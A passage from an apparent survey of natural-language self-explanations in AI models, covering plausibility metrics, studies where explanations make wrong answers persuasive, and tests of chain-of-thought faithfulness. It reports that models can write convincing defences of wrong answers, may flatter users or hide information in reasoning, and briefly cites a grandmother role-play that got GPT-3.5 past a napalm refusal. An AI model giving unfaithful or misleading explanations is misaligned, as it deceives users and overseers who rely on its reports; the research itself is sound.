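*Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025) used this method to rate conversations from 1 to 5 for naturalness, completeness and staying on topic. Three teacher models each answered four versions of the prompt, giving 12 ratings and 12 explanations for every conversation. The researchers averaged the ratings and had one of the teachers merge the explanations. They then trained Mistral-7B on 10,000 conversations from each of six datasets, with or without the explanations.

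Students trained with explanations had a lower loss than those trained without them for all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. The loss was measured on the ratings of 5,000 other conversations, and it is lower when the student assigns a higher probability to the teachers' rating. The students trained with explanations remained stable, but those trained without them often began to do worse on new conversations after one pass through the data, a sign that they were memorising the training examples.

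However, some kinds of random word sequences also helped, provided they shared vocabulary with the real explanations. Shah and colleagues suggest that the extra text acts as regularisation, making memorising harder. The shared words may also have given hints, since "repetitive" suggests a low rating for naturalness even in a jumbled sentence. In either case, the student could benefit without learning the teachers' reasons. Explanations of how confident a teacher was in its rating helped about as much as explanations of the rating itself.

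### When the claim holds

A model gains from an explanation only if its information is new, relevant to other examples and understandable to the model. The artificial tasks met these conditions and produced the largest gains. Human explanations of everyday sentences and common-sense questions mostly changed accuracy by less than two points, and there is little sign that they improve transfer.

The evidence on accidental patterns is more mixed. Lampinen and colleagues found a clear benefit, but Hase and Bansal found none. Shah and colleagues cite work by Ludan and colleagues in which training on explanations made language models rely less on misleading patterns.

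Hase and Bansal expected progress in language models to have two opposing effects. Models would need fewer explanations as they stored more knowledge, but would get better at using them. Dhaini and colleagues found that smaller models generally gained more from explanations than Llama-70B, which fits the first prediction. The four models they tested are well behind today's best, which probably already store most of what a crowd worker would write about babies or trucks. Explanations are more likely to help those models if they supply information missing from the training data, such as an organisation's unpublished rules for deciding a case.

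## Plausibility: explanations that convince readers

The plausibility of an explanation is how convincing it is to the people who read it. Suppose a reader r sees an input x, an answer y and an explanation z, and gives the explanation a rating s(r, x, y, z). The plausibility of z is its average rating over the intended readers:

P(z) = Eᵣ[s(r, x, y, z)].

The model that wrote the explanation does not appear in this formula. Two models that reach the same answer in different ways get the same score for the same explanation, even if it accurately describes only one of them.

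The formula includes readers, but Herrewijnen and colleagues complain that researchers often ignore differences in readers' expertise. A layperson may find an explanation of a diagnosis convincing because it uses technical terms, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. Some studies use no readers and instead measure how closely a model's explanation matches one written by a person. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that people often explain the same decision differently. People judging whether a post is hate speech, for example, may disagree about the label as well as the reasons.

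### Why word overlap is a poor measure

BLEU, the word-overlap score from machine translation, is a common way to compare a model's explanation with human ones. In its usual form,

BLEU = B × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4),

where pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the model's text that also occur in a reference text, and B is a penalty for texts shorter than the reference. Researchers usually report it on a scale from 0 to 100.

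Each test pair in e-SNLI has three human explanations. Camburu and colleagues compared the third with the other two and got a BLEU score of 22.51. Their predict-then-explain model scored 22.40 against the same references, although only about a third of its explanations were correct. The explain-then-predict model with attention scored 27.58, well above the human score, although about a third of its explanations were wrong. They concluded that BLEU was unreliable for this task.

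BLEU gives a low score to a good explanation whose reason differs from the one in the reference. In an example from *e-ViL*, the question is whether a girl in a photograph is happy. One correct explanation might mention her broad smile and another the goal her team has just scored, and the two would share almost no words. BLEU can also give a high score to a bad explanation that is worded much like a good one. One of the wrong explanations in Camburu and colleagues' experiments was 20 words long and one word away from being correct.

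### Ratings by people and by other models

*e-ViL* sets up a standard procedure for human ratings. Each rater first answers the question about the image, and the ratings of anyone who gets it wrong are discarded. The rater then sees the model's explanation and a human one, without knowing which is which, and says whether each justifies the answer. The replies "yes", "weak yes", "weak no" and "no" count as 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Three people rate each explanation, and *e-ViL* averages their scores.

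The explanation score S_E is the average rating, on a scale of 0 to 100, for a sample of 300 correctly answered questions. The task score S_T is the model's accuracy, and the overall score is

S_O = S_T × S_E.

On e-SNLI-VE, the e-UG model had an accuracy of 79.5% and an explanation score of 68.9, so its overall score was 0.795 × 68.9 = 54.8. Multiplying the two keeps a model from ranking high just by explaining a few easy cases well. On VQA-X, RVT wrote slightly better explanations than PJ-X, an older model (67.1 against 65.4). But PJ-X answered more questions correctly, so it had the higher overall score, 49.9 against 46.0.

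This formula in effect gives every explanation of a wrong answer a score of zero, a simplification the researchers adopted. A model would therefore get no credit for accurately reporting the bad reason behind a mistake.

The researchers then compared ten automatic scores with the human ratings of 3,566 explanations. The table shows rank correlations for four of the scores. A correlation of 1 means the score put the explanations in the same order as the raters did, and 0 means no relation.

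| Automatic score | All datasets | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.293 | 0.431 | 0.189 | 0.138 |
| METEOR | 0.288 | 0.438 | 0.186 | 0.113 |
| BLEURT | 0.248 | 0.338 | 0.208 | 0.128 |
| BLEU | 0.216 | 0.373 | 0.139 | 0.038 |

METEOR also counts synonyms as matches, BERTScore compares a language model's internal representations of words, and BLEURT is a model trained to predict human ratings. Even the best overall correlation with human ratings, 0.293, is weak. On VCR, whose questions about film scenes can have many good explanations, BLEU had no statistically significant relation to the ratings.

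A newer option is to have language models rate explanations. The survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) lists many such methods, including one in which several models vote to reduce the effect of their individual biases. Models' quality ratings can agree closely with those of people. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) compared model ratings with human annotators' ratings for 756 explanations and measured the agreement at 0.823, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

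Other model judges have done much worse. In *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024) had people and three open models score explanations from 1 to 5. People gave GPT-4's explanations an average of 4.85 for fluency, while Vicuna-33B gave them 1.30. On one set of sentence pairs, Mixtral-8x7B rated every answer equally convincing once it had the explanation. Newer judges are presumably better at recognising fluent English, but even a judge that reproduced human ratings perfectly would give high ratings to explanations that fool people.

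### Scores that check the explanation against the image

Plausibility can be a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that wrongly answers "noon" when asked what time of day a photograph shows. Its explanation mentions a clock on a building and shadows suggesting that the sun is at its peak. This explanation scores 0.88 out of 1 on an automatic measure of agreement with common sense.

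He and colleagues propose two other scores. For Visual Fidelity, one model turns the explanation into yes-or-no questions about the image, and another answers them from the image. The score is the share of "yes" answers. The explanation for "noon" gets only 0.50, because the image does not support some of its details.

Contrastiveness measures whether the explanation supports the chosen answer a₀ more than the alternatives. The program hides any mention of the answer options in the explanation. A natural language inference model then estimates the probability p(aⱼ) that the remaining text entails each option, and the score is

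S_C = p(a₀) / Σ p(aⱼ).

In the example, the probability is 0.98 for noon but also 0.72 for afternoon, so the score is only 0.57. The explanation mentions the clock but not the time it shows, which would have determined the answer.

The researchers tested these scores with three models on three datasets. On average, the common-sense score was only 0.011 higher for right answers than for wrong ones, while the product of the two new scores was 0.161 higher. But for GPT-4o's answers about photographs taken by blind people, the product was lower for right answers than for wrong ones, which He and colleagues attribute mainly to the dataset's overly strict marking.

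They also asked people to judge a model's answers without seeing the images, as a blind user would have to. On general-knowledge questions, showing the product next to the explanation raised people's accuracy by 11.1 percentage points compared with the explanation alone, and lowered the rate at which they believed wrong answers by 15.4 points. The results were nearly the same when the researchers labelled the product simply as the AI's confidence, so participants probably relied on the number more than on a closer reading of the explanation.

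### Whether a good explanation is evidence of good reasoning

A convincing explanation might still be indirect evidence that a model had good reasons for its answer. The main support for this idea is an experiment by Camburu and colleagues in which networks saw the hypothesis but not the premise. The networks could use accidental patterns to choose most labels correctly, but they could rarely explain those labels. On this argument, a model that explains its labels well has probably worked out how the two sentences are related.

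The strength of this evidence depends on the ratio

P(good explanation | sound reasoning) / P(good explanation | unsound reasoning).

As a rough illustration, if the numerator is the best e-SNLI model's score of 64% and the denominator is the hypothesis-only network's 7%, a good explanation would multiply the odds of sound reasoning by about nine.

This argument had a gap even in 2018. The hypothesis-only network wrote bad explanations because it did not receive the premise, but an ordinary model receives both sentences. It could predict the label from a telltale word in the hypothesis and then use both sentences to write a good explanation.

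The argument is weaker still for large language models, because they can write a good case for almost any answer. GPT-3 could write competitive explanations of the correct answers to questions it had got wrong. When Ajwani and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to defend wrong answers to common-sense questions, human raters gave the explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness.

One of their examples shows how mostly true statements can support a wrong answer. The premise is that two boys in shorts and sandals throw pebbles from a dirt path into water, and the hypothesis is that two boys are throwing pebbles into water. The correct label is "entailment". GPT-4's defence of "neutral" is that the hypothesis is accurate but leaves out details such as the boys' clothes. The hypothesis does leave them out, but it still follows from the premise, which is all that entailment requires.

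People also seem unable to tell whether an explanation is connected to the process that produced the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used DeepSeek R1's answers to difficult exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Some participants saw the reasoning R1 had written before it answered, and others saw a defence of the answer written afterwards by a different model, DeepSeek V3. In 83.0% of cases, participants said V3's text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's own reasoning. R1's reasoning may not be faithful either, but V3 had played no part in finding the answer. With texts like these, the ratio above is probably close to 1, so a convincing explanation is hardly any evidence of how the model reasoned.

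A bad explanation may be a useful warning that the answer is wrong. Participants accepted 86.7% of R1's answers when they found its reasoning helpful, but only 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. Their judgements were right more often when they found the reasoning unhelpful (66.7%, compared with 55.8%).

### Explanations that make wrong answers persuasive

Several studies have measured whether explanations lead people to believe wrong answers. Ajwani and colleagues took 500 common-sense questions and picked a wrong answer to each that was only slightly worse than the correct one. Three crowd workers rated how convincing the wrong answer was before and after reading a model's defence of it. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.53 with GPT-4's explanations, from 3.66 to 3.72 with Claude's and from 3.74 to 3.84 with GPT-3.5's.

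All three increases were statistically significant, but the last two were tiny. The comparison between the models is also unreliable. The ratings before anyone had read an explanation should have been about the same for all three, yet they differed by up to 0.78, more than the effect of any explanation.

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) studied correct answers as well as wrong ones. They used 100 common-sense questions, half of them about social situations, and collected 3,000 ratings of how likely an answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Raters saw an argument for the answer, an argument against it, or both, all written by GPT-4o. The researchers compared these ratings with earlier ones made without arguments.

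Arguments in favour of an answer raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 points on the social questions and 0.45 on the others, but lowered the ratings of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that people become suspicious when someone argues for the obvious. Together, these changes shrank the average gap between correct and wrong answers from 1.76 to 1.03 points on the social questions and from 1.94 to 1.05 on the others.

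The researchers also gave the same task to 17 language models. Arguments for wrong answers raised the models' ratings of those answers by 0.82 to 1.03 points on average, about twice as much as they raised people's ratings. This is another reason to be cautious about using models as judges, since a persuasive explanation may mislead them more than it misleads people.

Fan and colleagues had 205 participants rate their trust in an AI's answers to 40 multiple-choice questions, on a scale from 1 to 7. Thirty of the answers were wrong, and each came with an explanation by Llama-3.3-70B. In about 65% of cases, participants said they based their trust on the explanation. In these cases, their average trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that was not statistically significant.

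This near-equality is partly a selection effect, because people who spotted an error were likely to say they had relied on their own knowledge. Participants who gave that reason rated wrong answers at 4.47 and right ones at 5.76. Across all cases, right answers got about 0.4 points more trust. Explanations misled people most on hard questions, where they were least able to check the answer and trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones. On easy questions, wrong answers averaged 3.69 and right ones 4.98.

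In these three studies, the researchers chose the wrong answers and had a model defend them. Palod and colleagues instead used mistakes that R1 had actually made. They recruited people who had finished high school but would struggle to solve the exam questions themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five conditions:

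| What participants saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| V3's argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| V3's arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| A summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues found that showing people R1's full reasoning raised their acceptance of correct answers by almost 15 points and left their acceptance of wrong ones about the same. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest when people saw arguments for and against. These results are more favourable than the paper's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments make people accept answers whether or not they are correct. But each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference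 of seven points could easily be due to chance.

Presenting both sides did not help the participants in Palta and colleagues' study. It reduced the gap between correct and wrong answers to 0.97 points on the social questions and 1.46 on the other questions. The participants probably knew most of the answers already, so an argument against a correct answer could only add doubt.

### Clinicians with text and image explanations

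In 2021, Camburu and Akata called for user studies of natural-language explanations. Camburu later co-authored one, *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024), with 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was absent, maybe present or definitely present. The suggestions were right 70% of the time.

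Each participant saw 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions. The suggestion came with no explanation, a sentence, a saliency map, or both. A saliency map is a highlight explanation that colours the image regions that mattered most. The sentences came from a predict-then-explain model trained on MIMIC-NLE, the dataset taken from radiologists' reports. Three radiologists judged whether the suggestions were right and how much correct information each explanation contained.

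Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants who saw only a sentence were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who saw both kinds of explanation, and 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw only a map. When the suggestion was right but the explanation contained many errors, participants who saw only a sentence were 5.7 points more accurate than those who saw both, and 6.6 points more accurate than those who saw only a map. In both situations, participants tended to agree with the AI more when they saw only a sentence.

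Participants nevertheless preferred the sentences. About 39% ranked the version with sentences alone first, compared with 7% for maps alone. They also thought the version with maps was 17% less accurate than the one with sentences, although both used the same model.

A correct explanation could also mislead participants. When a wrong suggestion came with a sentence that the radiologists had rated relatively highly, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation. Such a sentence may accurately describe a shadow on the lung even though the AI has suggested the wrong cause.

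Sentences and maps together worked best when good explanations accompanied correct suggestions and bad explanations accompanied wrong ones. In these cases, participants were 6.3 points more accurate than without an explanation and 7.1 points more accurate than with a sentence alone. The map may have helped them check the sentence by showing where to look.

An average can hide this kind of over-reliance. Suppose that a model is right with probability a, and that explanations raise people's acceptance of right answers by d₁ and of wrong answers by d₂. The change in people's accuracy is

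a × d₁ − (1 − a) × d₂.

In Palod and colleagues' study, one-sided arguments raised the acceptance of right answers by 13.6 percentage points and of wrong answers by 3.8. Half of the answers were right, so accuracy should have risen by about five points, which is close to the actual gain. If 90% had been right, the same effects would have raised accuracy by about 12 points, although people would still have accepted more wrong answers than they would without the arguments.

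Higher average accuracy doesn't rule out over-reliance. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), a study of how well language models evaluate trust, 20 volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by about 29% and their confidence by about 25%. If the model was usually right, much of the gain in accuracy could have come from volunteers agreeing with it more often.

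### Judging explanations by the actions they support

In July 2026, Herrewijnen and colleagues argued that researchers should judge self-explanations by their "actionability", meaning how well they help people make informed decisions and take effective action. In their view, a convincing self-explanation can be useful even if its faithfulness is questionable. For example, a medical system could present the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. The doctor would evaluate the text as an argument rather than treat it as a report of what happened inside the model.

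They suggest two other uses for language models. A model could put the output of technical explanation tools into plain words, with safeguards to stop it from inventing or omitting causes. Several models could also offer different viewpoints to people deliberating about a decision. To measure actionability, Herrewijnen and colleagues propose experiments that compare people's decisions with and without explanations. The experiments would record accuracy, time, workload and how often people do harm by overruling the system.

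The X-ray study is an experiment of this kind, and it supports their view that ratings are not enough. The clinicians liked the sentences best, but they were worse at catching the AI's mistakes with sentences alone than with maps, so measuring only preference would have led researchers to choose the wrong design.

Herrewijnen and colleagues still want explanations to be faithful as well as actionable, and they concede that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Their medical example fits poorly with this concession. A doctor who reads that an X-ray shows fluid in the left lung can check the image. If the fluid is there and supports the diagnosis, it doesn't matter for the patient whether it influenced the model.

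The concession is more convincing when the action depends on how the model behaves. Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, but the applicant is told that the reason was existing debts. The applicant could pay off the debts, apply again and get the same refusal, even though the explanation might be highly plausible and the advice to reduce debt might be sensible. To find out whether an explanation supports this kind of action, researchers would have to change the debts in the application and see whether the model's decision changed.

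## Faithfulness: whether the explanation matches the model's reasoning

An explanation is faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a definition from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that many later researchers use. If a model refuses a loan because of the applicant's postcode, an explanation that cites the applicant's debts is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds.

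They add that this definition is only intuitive, because researchers have not agreed on what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two such processes. The definition still rules out some ways of measuring faithfulness. People can't judge it by reading explanations, because anyone who already knew how the model had reasoned would not need an explanation. Comparing explanations with correct labels doesn't work either, since wrong answers need explaining too. Showing that explanations help people make better decisions is also not enough. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the highlighted words because they look sensible, and would do better at their task, but the highlights would never show what the model had used.

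### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rely on three assumptions, but left open whether those assumptions are true. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three are false for large language models.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, so an explanation is unfaithful if a person or program using it would predict different answers from the model's. Taken literally, the assumption is false, because models can reach the same answers by different methods. A model that adds by carrying the 1 will agree with one that combines a rough estimate with a last digit, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does, on every sum they both get right. Someone told that the second model carries the 1 could correctly predict those answers and still be wrong about its method. Comparing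 predictions can therefore show that an explanation is unfaithful, but not that it is faithful.

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model can give different answers, and different explanations, when run twice on the same input. Researchers can handle this by running the model many times and comparing how often each answer occurs. Herrewijnen and colleagues also cite a finding that models with similar performance can produce very different explanations. This is weaker evidence against the assumption, because two equally accurate models may disagree on many individual questions.

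According to the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation should then stay much the same when a small change to the input leaves the answer unchanged. But it is hard to decide which inputs are similar. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a language model's answer, and that adding "Please answer this question" can make it less accurate. When researchers insert a word and the answer changes, the cause may be the word's meaning or just the fact that the input was edited. They could estimate the effect of editing alone by making several irrelevant edits and counting how often the answer changes.

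The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Highlight explanations rely on it, as do tests that erase highlighted words to see whether the answer changes. Jacovi and Goldberg say they do not necessarily endorse the assumption, and it fails even for the phrase "not interesting", where the effect of the second word depends on the first. A natural-language explanation can describe such an interaction, but many tests of these explanations still change one word at a time.

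Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a language model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. Some models still predict a sentiment after researchers remove every word that expresses one. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that this can count as evidence against an explanation that cites those words. They also worry that damaged text may make a model refuse to answer, and that artificial test inputs may contain patterns a model can exploit to pass.

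### Faithfulness as a matter of degree

A short explanation approximates a much larger computation, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore thought it unproductive to keep using counterexamples to show that no method was perfectly faithful. They called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and asked for a graded measure of faithfulness, leaving the details to other researchers. Under such a measure, a method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some inputs but not others.

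*Walk the Talk?* (2025) proposes a measure of this kind. It compares two quantities for each concept in a question, such as an applicant's debts. The causal effect is how much changing the concept changes the model's answer. The explanation-implied effect is the probability that the model's explanations, for the original question and for changed versions of it, imply that the concept influenced the answer. The faithfulness F(x) for a question x is how well the two quantities align across the concepts, and the faithfulness for a set of questions X is the average,

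F(X) = (1/|X|) Σ F(x).

Suppose changing the postcode often reverses a bank model's decisions, but changing the debts hardly ever does. If the model's explanations mention debts 90% of the time and postcodes 5% of the time, it will score badly. It would score better if they mentioned the postcode more often. However, the score covers only the concepts the researchers thought to test.

### Introspective explanations and rationalisations

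In their work on self-driving cars, Kim and colleagues contrast rationalisations with introspective explanations, which are based on the system's internal state. They wanted explanations to help people accept the car, anticipate what it will do, and communicate with it. Rationalisations can help with acceptance but are less useful for the other two.

To make explanations more introspective, one self-driving system bases them on the same parts of the video that the car's controller attends to. Parts outside the controller's attention cannot affect its output, while those inside it may or may not. This narrows down the possible reasons for the output without identifying the actual one.

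The two definitions can classify the same explanation differently, because Jacovi and Goldberg ask whether it is accurate and Kim and colleagues ask where it came from. A rationalisation may be accurate because its writer knows how self-driving cars usually behave, while an explanation drawn from the model's internal state may misreport that state.

### Explanatory and causal faithfulness

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness means that the explanation reflects how the model made its decision. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the explanation. In an explain-then-predict model, the probability p(y | x, z) of an answer y must change when the explanation z changes and the input x stays fixed. A predict-then-explain model can have at most explanatory faithfulness, because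 it produces the answer before the explanation.

An answer can also depend on a text that does not report the real reasons for it. The e-SNLI classifier that read only explanations could have chosen "neutral" just because an explanation contained the phrase "doesn't imply". Siegel and colleagues warn that a model might use words differently from people, or hide information in them. They recommend measuring separately whether the answer depends on the text and whether the text reports the real reasons, partly because more capable models may not need written reasoning for many tasks.

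In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how far a model's answers depend on the reasoning it writes before them. They gave eight sets of multiple-choice questions to an assistant model with 175 billion parameters. In one test, they cut off its chain of thought after each sentence and asked for an answer. In another, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. For example, one question said that 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. The model correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population owned at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%.

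The table shows four of the eight sets. A higher dependence score means the answer changed more often, and 0 would mean it never changed.

| Questions | Dependence, text cut short | Dependence, mistake added | Effect of chain of thought on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.0 points |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 points |
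| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.8 points |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy. How much the answer depended on the reasoning had little to do with how much the reasoning improved accuracy. LogiQA had the second-highest dependence scores, but its accuracy rose by only one point. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots did not improve accuracy over using no reasoning, so the benefit did not come just from extra computing time. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy, which suggests that the original wording did not carry hidden information useful to the model.

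On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model. Lanham and colleagues conclude that larger models produce less faithful reasoning on most of these tasks. The result shows only that the larger models' answers depend less on the written reasoning. A model that can answer an easy question at once doesn't need written reasoning, but what it writes may still be accurate. Lanham and colleagues themselves say that reasoning written after the conclusion is settled isn't necessarily unfaithful.

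Researchers do not yet use these terms consistently. Siegel and colleagues list this experiment under causal faithfulness, while Cheah and colleagues, who include three of the same researchers, list it under explanatory faithfulness. Later experiments in Sun's 2026 thesis suggest that even tests of the same kind measure different things. Models trained to do better on one test that edits the chain of thought did not consistently improve on other such tests.

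### Hard cases

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, imagine a language model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation cites the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level, but the model used the day of the week of the appointment. The explanation is unfaithful even if the prediction is right and the blood results support it. A doctor who checked those results would find nothing wrong and would have no warning that the next prediction might fail.

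Conversely, a poor explanation of a wrong answer can be faithful. Suppose a model reads that a white race dog runs on the track and decides this entails that the dog runs around his yard. It explains, "Both sentences are about a white race dog that runs." If the model really does choose "entailment" whenever two sentences share enough words, this explanation is faithful, even though a reader would rate it poorly for giving a bad reason.

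A decision with two sufficient causes is harder to classify. Suppose a bank's model refuses anyone who has large debts or lives in a certain postcode, and an applicant meets both conditions. The decision would change only if the applicant both paid off the debts and moved house. Cheah and colleagues count an inserted word as a "necessary factor" only if inserting it changes the answer. By that standard, neither the debts nor the postcode influenced the refusal, and a faithful explanation would mention neither. Shapley values would instead split the credit equally between them. "Because of your debts" names a real cause, but it misleads an applicant who wants to know what to change. The best explanation is a sentence saying that either condition was enough, which a highlight cannot show.

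Context can also make a faithful explanation look unfaithful. Agarwal and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 refused to say how to make napalm and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words. It complied when the user asked it to play a grandmother who had worked in a napalm factory. They infer that these words had not caused the refusal. But the words may have caused the first refusal, and the role-play may have outweighed them the second time. Removing them from the first request would be a better test.

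Every short explanation leaves something out. An explanation could include every influential word by repeating the whole input, but Siegel and colleagues point out that a useful explanation also leaves out what did not matter. An omission is serious when the missing factor had more effect than the ones mentioned. "Refused because of your debts" is acceptable if income played a small part, but not if the postcode mattered most. Sun cites work by Zaman and Srivastava suggesting that a chain of thought may omit an influential cue because the model had too little room to write, which would make the text incomplete rather than unfaithful. Researchers could check this by letting the model write more. Until they do, the omission will mislead readers whether the text is incomplete or unfaithful.

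### The sceptical argument

One can set out the case for distrusting self-explanations in three steps:

1. Training teaches models to write text that resembles people's justifications.
2. Writing an explanation is a further computation, with no guaranteed link to the computation that produced the answer.
3. So nobody can assume that the explanation matches the model's reasoning.

Agarwal and colleagues support the first step. Language models learn from trillions of words and word fragments of human writing, which makes their explanations plausible by default. Developers then train them on people's ratings of their replies, which rewards explanations that seem coherent to raters who can't see how the model reached its answer. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that this training could reduce faithfulness, but they do not test this. Cheah and colleagues cite research in which such training improved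 faithfulness in some settings. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), which measures faithfulness by altering models' activations, found that explanations GPT-4o rated as more plausible also tended to be more faithful, though the sample was small.

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that when a user asks a model to explain its output, the model runs again and predicts a likely continuation, one word after another. A true explanation of the mechanism would have to refer to the training data, parameters or activations involved. If the model has no access to these, Sarkar says, its explanation cannot reflect them, even when the user asks for the answer and the explanation in one message. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe, and wants chatbots to say that they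 cannot explain their own behaviour.

Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this argument and add two more. Asking a model for an explanation may change its decision, and models may give misleading reasons because they flatter users, invent facts or have biases. A changed decision makes it uncertain which decision the explanation describes, but does not make the explanation false, because the model could still explain its new answer accurately.

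The first two steps are enough to establish the third, that agreement is not guaranteed. Sarkar's much stronger claim, that agreement is impossible, depends on whether the model has access to what happened when it answered.

### What a model can read from its own computation

Most current language models are transformers, a kind of network in which the processing of each word can draw on results from earlier words. In each layer, an attention step computes

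oₜ = Σ aₜₛ vₛ

for the word at position t, where the sum runs over the positions s up to and including t. The model calculates vₛ from the activations at position s, and the weight aₜₛ sets how much of it to use. When the model writes an explanation, the question and the answer are earlier text, so it can draw on activations that helped to produce the answer. If the request comes in a later message, the system either has these activations in storage or recomputes them from the same text. Sarkar is right that the explanation takes another run of the model, but that run can include the relevant activations from the first.

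This access is partial. Each layer can use only what lower layers computed at earlier positions, so the model can't use the final layer's output when it computes later words. It also can't inspect its parameters or look up its training data, both part of what Sarkar says is missing. It might be able to report that the postcode counted against an applicant, but not that it learned this from a few hundred old loan records.

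A model that can read its own activations may not use them to explain itself, and training on human text does little to make it do so. Cheah and colleagues trained two small models to predict whether an inserted word or phrase had changed their own answers. The correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from near zero to over 0.66, but the models still had difficulty mentioning the influential words when they explained their answers. The higher correlation is also not clear evidence that the models consulted their activations, because they could have learned which words usually matter. An explanation can likewise be accurate without access to the activations, just as an outsider can correctly guess why someone acted, though accuracy would be less likely.

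### What evidence would show a link

If an explanation draws on the reasons for an answer, it should change when those reasons change. The easiest check is to edit the input and see whether the explanation mentions the edits that affect the answer and omits the ones that don't. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such tests show only self-consistency. A model's explanations can be consistent with its answers even if it computes the two with entirely separate parameters. They compare the tests to a police interrogation, in which a suspect whose answers are consistent may not have been asked the right question yet.

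Siegel and colleagues reply that if editing the input changes the model's answer, researchers know that its reasoning depends on the edited part and can check whether the explanation reports this. This is a good defence of the tests as measures of accuracy, which is all that Jacovi and Goldberg's definition requires. But the tests do not show that the explanation came from the model's internal state, which is what Kim and colleagues mean by "introspective". Researchers could look for evidence of that by comparing the model with outside observers who see the same text, since an advantage for the model would suggest privileged access.

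More direct evidence would come from changing the model's activations but not its input. In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. They could copy the activations that carry the postcode from an approved application into the run on a refused one. If the model now approves the loan, the postcode mattered. To test the explanation, they would apply the same patch but keep the word "refused" in the text, since the explanation might otherwise change only because the model has a different answer to justify. If the model stops citing the postcode, its explanation depends on the same activations as its decision. If it cites the debts with or without the patch, the explanation probably has another source. Patching activations that do not affect the decision should leave the stated reason unchanged.

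The results of such an experiment depend on which activations are chosen, and Sun notes that these methods usually have to assume which internal states or concepts are relevant. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that nobody knows how much the computations behind an answer and its explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful. Examining activations can also give misleading results. Siegel and colleagues describe a method that used activations to detect when a model gives an answer it "knows" to be untrue, but later work found that the method often picked up unrelated features instead. Siegel and colleagues think reliable measurement may need both kinds of test.

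## Testing faithfulness by changing the input

Most tests of faithfulness use only a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers change the input, run the model again, and compare the answers and explanations. This works even for commercial models whose activations outsiders cannot examine.

### Looking for contradictions

Suppose a model answers two questions about the same photograph. It says that there is an animal in the picture because there is a dog, but that there is no husky because there is no dog. According to *Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019), such a contradiction means that an explanation is unfaithful, that the model reasoned badly in at least one case, or both. The contradiction alone doesn't show which, because the model might have recognised the dog when processing the first question and missed it when processing the second, and then both explanations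 would be faithful.

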